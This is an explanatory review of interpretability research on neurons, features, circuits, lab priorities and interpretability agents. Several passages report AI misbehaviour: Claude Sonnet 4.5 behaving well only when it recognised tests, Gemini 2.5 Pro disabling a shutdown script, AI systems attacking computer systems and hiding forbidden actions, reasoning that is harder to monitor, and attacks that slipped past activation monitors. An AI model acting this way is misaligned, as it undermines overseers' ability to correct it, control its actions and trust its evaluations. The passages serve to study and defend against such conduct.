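Researchers turned to features because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Several recent studies argue that the field gave up on neurons too early.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research organisation Transluce, points out that earlier work had unfairly compared features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP as the search method, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement, matching the best feature circuits. The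 Transluce team also found small groups of neurons for the step from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. But the agreement test used four simple sentence patterns and a logit difference between two verb forms, so it is narrow in the same way as the IOI study.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features closely match single neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Most features that appeared in both transcoders matched neurons. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 units you get by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. This is good evidence that many of the other features reflect the training run rather than the model.

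In their tests on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching feature fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neurons were also harder to interpret at moderate activations than at their strongest.

The broadest claim comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image model and a source of well-known examples of polysemantic neurons, with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, the share of easily interpretable neurons rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of the units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, again counting positive and negative activations separately, while another 7% have two related jobs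 and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

On this account, a neuron's apparently unrelated functions usually develop from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The image experiment is strong evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that model. But Cammarata calls the language figures preliminary and says they depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job.

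In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) objects that the results also depend on the text. A neuron may have one clear function on ordinary documents but behave differently on unfamiliar input, where researchers most need an explanation. The user proposes testing on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that neurons do worse on such text. But the concern is reasonable, because error nodes replaced almost all the features for the garbled malware request.

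Goodfire's companion post, as testingthewaters summarises it, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The same objection applies here, because this average could hide prompts on which the weak activations matter a great deal.

Neither side's evidence shows whether interpretable neurons lead to interpretable circuits. Even if every neuron in a model had an understandable role, the model could still use thousands of them on one prompt and mostly different ones on the next.

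### Which omissions each unit reduces

| Unit or method | Omission it reduces | Omission it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | parts of the model that fall outside the chosen units | separate mechanisms inside one component |
| Neurons | mechanisms that share an MLP block | concepts spread over several neurons, and why heads attend where they do |
| Features | concepts that no single neuron represents | computation that the features fail to reproduce |
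| Attribution graphs | parallel active paths, and mechanisms used on only some prompts | attention patterns, inactive features and the sources of error nodes |
| Graphs with attention added | why a head attends to a token | why it doesn't attend to others, and the sources of error nodes |

Even together, these methods would have trouble with dormant backups, because the backups contribute nothing for a graph to trace, however small its units are.

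## Depth on one model or breadth across mechanisms and models

An attribution graph covers many mechanisms at once but leaves out much of how each one works. The IOI study instead examined one sentence pattern in one small model in detail. Researchers have limited time and computing power, so they usually have to choose between breadth and depth.

Depth produces claims precise enough for others to test. Wang and colleagues named 26 heads and gave each one a role. Later researchers could therefore find out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text, and which missing inputs stop the circuit from reproducing the model's errors. They would have had much less to correct if the paper had only reported that some late heads copy names.

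Breadth can mean covering more inputs, mechanisms, components or models.

| Breadth over | Example | What it revealed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | McDougall and colleagues followed head 10.7 through ordinary web text | the head's general role | every other head |
| Mechanisms | Chughtai and colleagues looked for every kind of contributor to factual recall | four mechanisms instead of one | most effects through later components |
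| Components | Ameisen and colleagues traced all the active features on a prompt | parallel paths to one answer | why heads attend where they do |
| Models | Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested entity binding in nine models | the same three mechanisms in each | eight of the ten tasks, for seven of the models |

Comparing models is also difficult because their components have no built-in correspondence. Head 9.9 in one model, for example, has no particular counterpart in another. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of code models, points out the same problem for features extracted from each model separately. Researchers therefore tend to compare what components do, or the algorithm they carry out, which is a looser standard than matching the components themselves.

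### Whether a circuit holds in other models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give the most encouraging evidence in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ran EAP-IG at each of the 154 saved checkpoints and, each time, kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of this search because of the compute required.

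Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training across the models, during or just before the models learned IOI. Later in training, some heads lost their roles and others took them over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits with similar types of components. Tigges and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn something about larger models by studying circuits in small ones.

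This is good evidence that known mechanisms recur, but weaker evidence that the models have no others. The researchers scored heads for four roles that earlier work had described, so a head with an unfamiliar role would not have stood out. They also checked the algorithm only for IOI and, briefly, Greater-Than. For the other two tasks, they confirmed only that Pythia still relies mainly on MLP blocks.

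They found that heads with the same role can have opposite effects in different models. On IOI, copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small by making the correct name less likely, but help the Pythia models by making the wrong name less likely. In Pythia, both names are already strong predictions when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. A researcher who applied the label "negative name mover" from GPT-2 small to Pythia would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

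Other findings don't transfer even within the Pythia family. The advantage of function vector heads depends on model size, and the number of heads needed to switch an IOI answer varies between training runs. The broad algorithm for a task seems to carry over better than the number of heads or their importance.

Models can also represent the same kind of information in different layers. *What, Where, and How* applied the same method to four combinations of model and programming language. Its prompts shared a concept, such as a loop, and varied in everything else. The layers that represent code structure came early in DeepSeek and late in Qwen, which the paper calls "a per-model fact, not a general one". The concepts that the programming languages share most were the same across models, but the amount of sharing differed.

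Researchers also look for generality across tasks within one model. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 finding by Merullo and colleagues that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. This could mean that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks. But Li and Subramani's own circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped even between unrelated tasks, so a large overlap is by itself weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

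### A circuit study at 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. It studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the text of the correct answer to the matching letter. Logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that directly affect the answer.

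The study then compressed the queries, keys and values of the "correct letter" heads into far fewer dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third option". But when the researchers gave the options random labels, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. A signal for list position should work whatever letter labels the option, so the heads probably use other information too.

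The methods therefore worked on a much larger model, but the explanation was still tied to one prompt format. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, describes the study as an "intensive, months-long effort" and takes the weaker results as a sign that other parts of the model must be involved. That is possible, but the study itself concludes only that there is more to learn about these heads.

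### Presence and absence

One well-controlled experiment can show that a model has a certain mechanism, but to show that the model has no other mechanism for the same behaviour, researchers would have to rule out every alternative on every relevant input. That requires a complete circuit, and Tigges and colleagues note that no definitive test of completeness exists. They add that researchers seldom use the best-known test, which Wang and colleagues devised for IOI, because it is complex and takes too much computation.

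A simple calculation shows how easily a sample of prompts can miss a rare mechanism. Suppose a model uses it on a share p of the prompts. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts include no example of it is

P(missed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a mechanism acts on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 70, the number of IOI prompts that Tigges and colleagues used, has a 49% chance of including none of them. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts. Even with that many prompts, a search that averages over them may discard the mechanism, and adding more from the same template won't reveal a mechanism that works only on other kinds of text.

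Many safety questions are about whether something is absent, such as a hidden goal. For others, a single positive finding is enough. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) discusses an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Researchers then made a vector representing awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

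Google DeepMind uses this case to argue that partial understanding can be enough. It was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, provided that the intervention did not itself cause the bad behaviour. But the true rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested. Google DeepMind also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without making it more likely to attempt blackmail. A team that had tried only one of those vectors might have concluded that the 0% was accurate.

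### What the laboratories now prioritise

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved most of their emphasis elsewhere.

Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025. Its interpretability team was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made towards reverse-engineering whole networks. The reasons it gave include superposition, persistent errors in feature-based reconstructions, and self-repair, which prevents ablations from giving clean results. Models also now do much of their work through long written reasoning and tool use, which the usual methods handle badly.

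The team still calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not rule out success. But it wants to judge such work by whether it helps with a concrete task, such as extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It gives open-ended projects about two weeks to show promise. It is also wary of studying very small models such as GPT-2 small, because researchers may find quirks that don't occur in the most capable models.

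Neel Nanda, who leads this work, also co-wrote the 2023 paper that criticised narrow circuit analysis. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that he now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. This view goes further than the 2023 paper, which called for wider circuit studies rather than fewer.

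Studying internal mechanisms is sometimes unnecessary. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction to prioritise. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

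That approach depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants better ways to monitor what happens inside a model.

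According to the update, from 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations need depth, as circuit studies do, but they aim to find out what one model was "thinking" during one event, so their findings don't have to hold for a whole task.

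### Arguments against reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole approach is based on a mistake. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists don't explain by following every molecule or neuron. Their main argument is that if an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind captured everything important about a model, the model itself could be compressed to a far smaller size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte.

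This is a strong argument against expecting a complete explanation to fit in a paragraph, but a weaker one against circuit studies, which explain one behaviour at a time and can build up a longer account. Some behaviours can also be explained briefly, as the work on addition shows.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing when they argue that a short explanation tends to leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise. The IOI circuit, for example, had to more than triple in size before it reproduced most of GPT-2 small's errors.

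Some researchers recommend working from the top down, by looking for patterns of activity across many neurons and using these to monitor or change a model. This avoids tracing every component, but it can miss unusual cases, because a pattern that represents honesty on most prompts may not do so on all of them.

Another objection comes from the philosophy of mind, in which a mental state such as pain is multiply realizable if different physical systems can produce it. On this argument, neural networks can also produce the same behaviour through many different internal states, so explaining one of them may not help researchers predict or control the behaviour.

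Supporters of the argument cite the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. They also cite Bailey and colleagues (2024), who searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. The attacks produced harmful output more than 90% of the time, and monitors that read the model's activations caught almost none of it. The researchers retrained a monitor on all the previous attacks more than 70 times in a row, and each time a new attack got past it.

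Both experiments show that networks can produce a behaviour in several ways when someone removes layers or designs inputs to fool a monitor, but not that they do so in ordinary use. The attacks also count against the top-down alternative, because the monitors that failed included simple probes of activity across many neurons. Still, the argument gives a good reason to distrust generalising from one explained case to all the others, especially when someone is trying to evade detection.

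### Arguments for continuing

Defenders of reverse engineering object mostly to how the laboratories want to measure progress. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world even once they had them, let alone beforehand. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many researchers believe these can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

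*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically to using the same benchmark to compare methods that look inside a model with methods that only use its outputs. Methods that look inside take more work, and the interpretability work that survives such a comparison will be the work that scores well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding or to improving the metric.

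The pragmatic approach partly answers this, because Google DeepMind also accepts a correct prediction as a test. Someone who claims to understand a mechanism could predict which small change to a prompt will change the model's behaviour. A circuit study could meet this standard by predicting new errors, which would be a harder test than another faithfulness score on the original prompts. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey's team also finds such tasks useful as a final check, but not much help during the research.

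If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, one of the obstacles on Google DeepMind's list is smaller than it seemed. Self-repair and the length of modern models' reasoning would still be obstacles.

### Whether AI agents make breadth cheap

Studying more mechanisms and models takes a lot of researchers' time, which AI agents could reduce. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits with 143 components in total. For each component, the agent looked at experimental results, proposed three to five hypotheses, ran new experiments and revised its ideas. It could write its own prompts, patch activations, inspect attention and see which tokens a component favoured. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the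 published ones.

Over three runs per circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step did about as well, so the agent's extra experiments did not consistently improve its score.

The agreement may also partly reflect memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number. (It also listed two duplicate token heads that are not in that class.) To find out how much this mattered, they mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

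result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance fell substantially only when α was above 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. At lower values, either its memory or the remaining signal could explain why performance did not fall much.

Comparing an agent with published work can also penalise it for being right. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160m a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from The Pile, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the label is doubtful as a general description. Having agents recheck labels adds useful breadth, since few researchers would do this by hand for every label in an old paper.

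Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. They swap the weights that control where the heads attend (KQ), then separately those that control what they write (OV), and average the changes in the model's output:

distance = ½ (change from KQ swap + change from OV swap)

Each grouping gets a score from −1 to 1, which is higher when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. On the largest circuit, which has 64 heads and tracks objects in boxes, the corresponding scores were 0.17, −0.13 and −0.24. The agent found some of the structure in both circuits but much less than the human researchers had.

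Newer models are more capable than Opus 4.1, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. But a more capable agent would have the same limitation in this experiment, because the researchers supplied the list of components to explain. The agent could correct a head's label, but it could not find a mechanism that the published circuit had left out. Agents could instead run the completeness and transfer tests that researchers skip because of the work involved. That would save researchers' time, but each test would still need computing power, and there would be just as many combinations to test.
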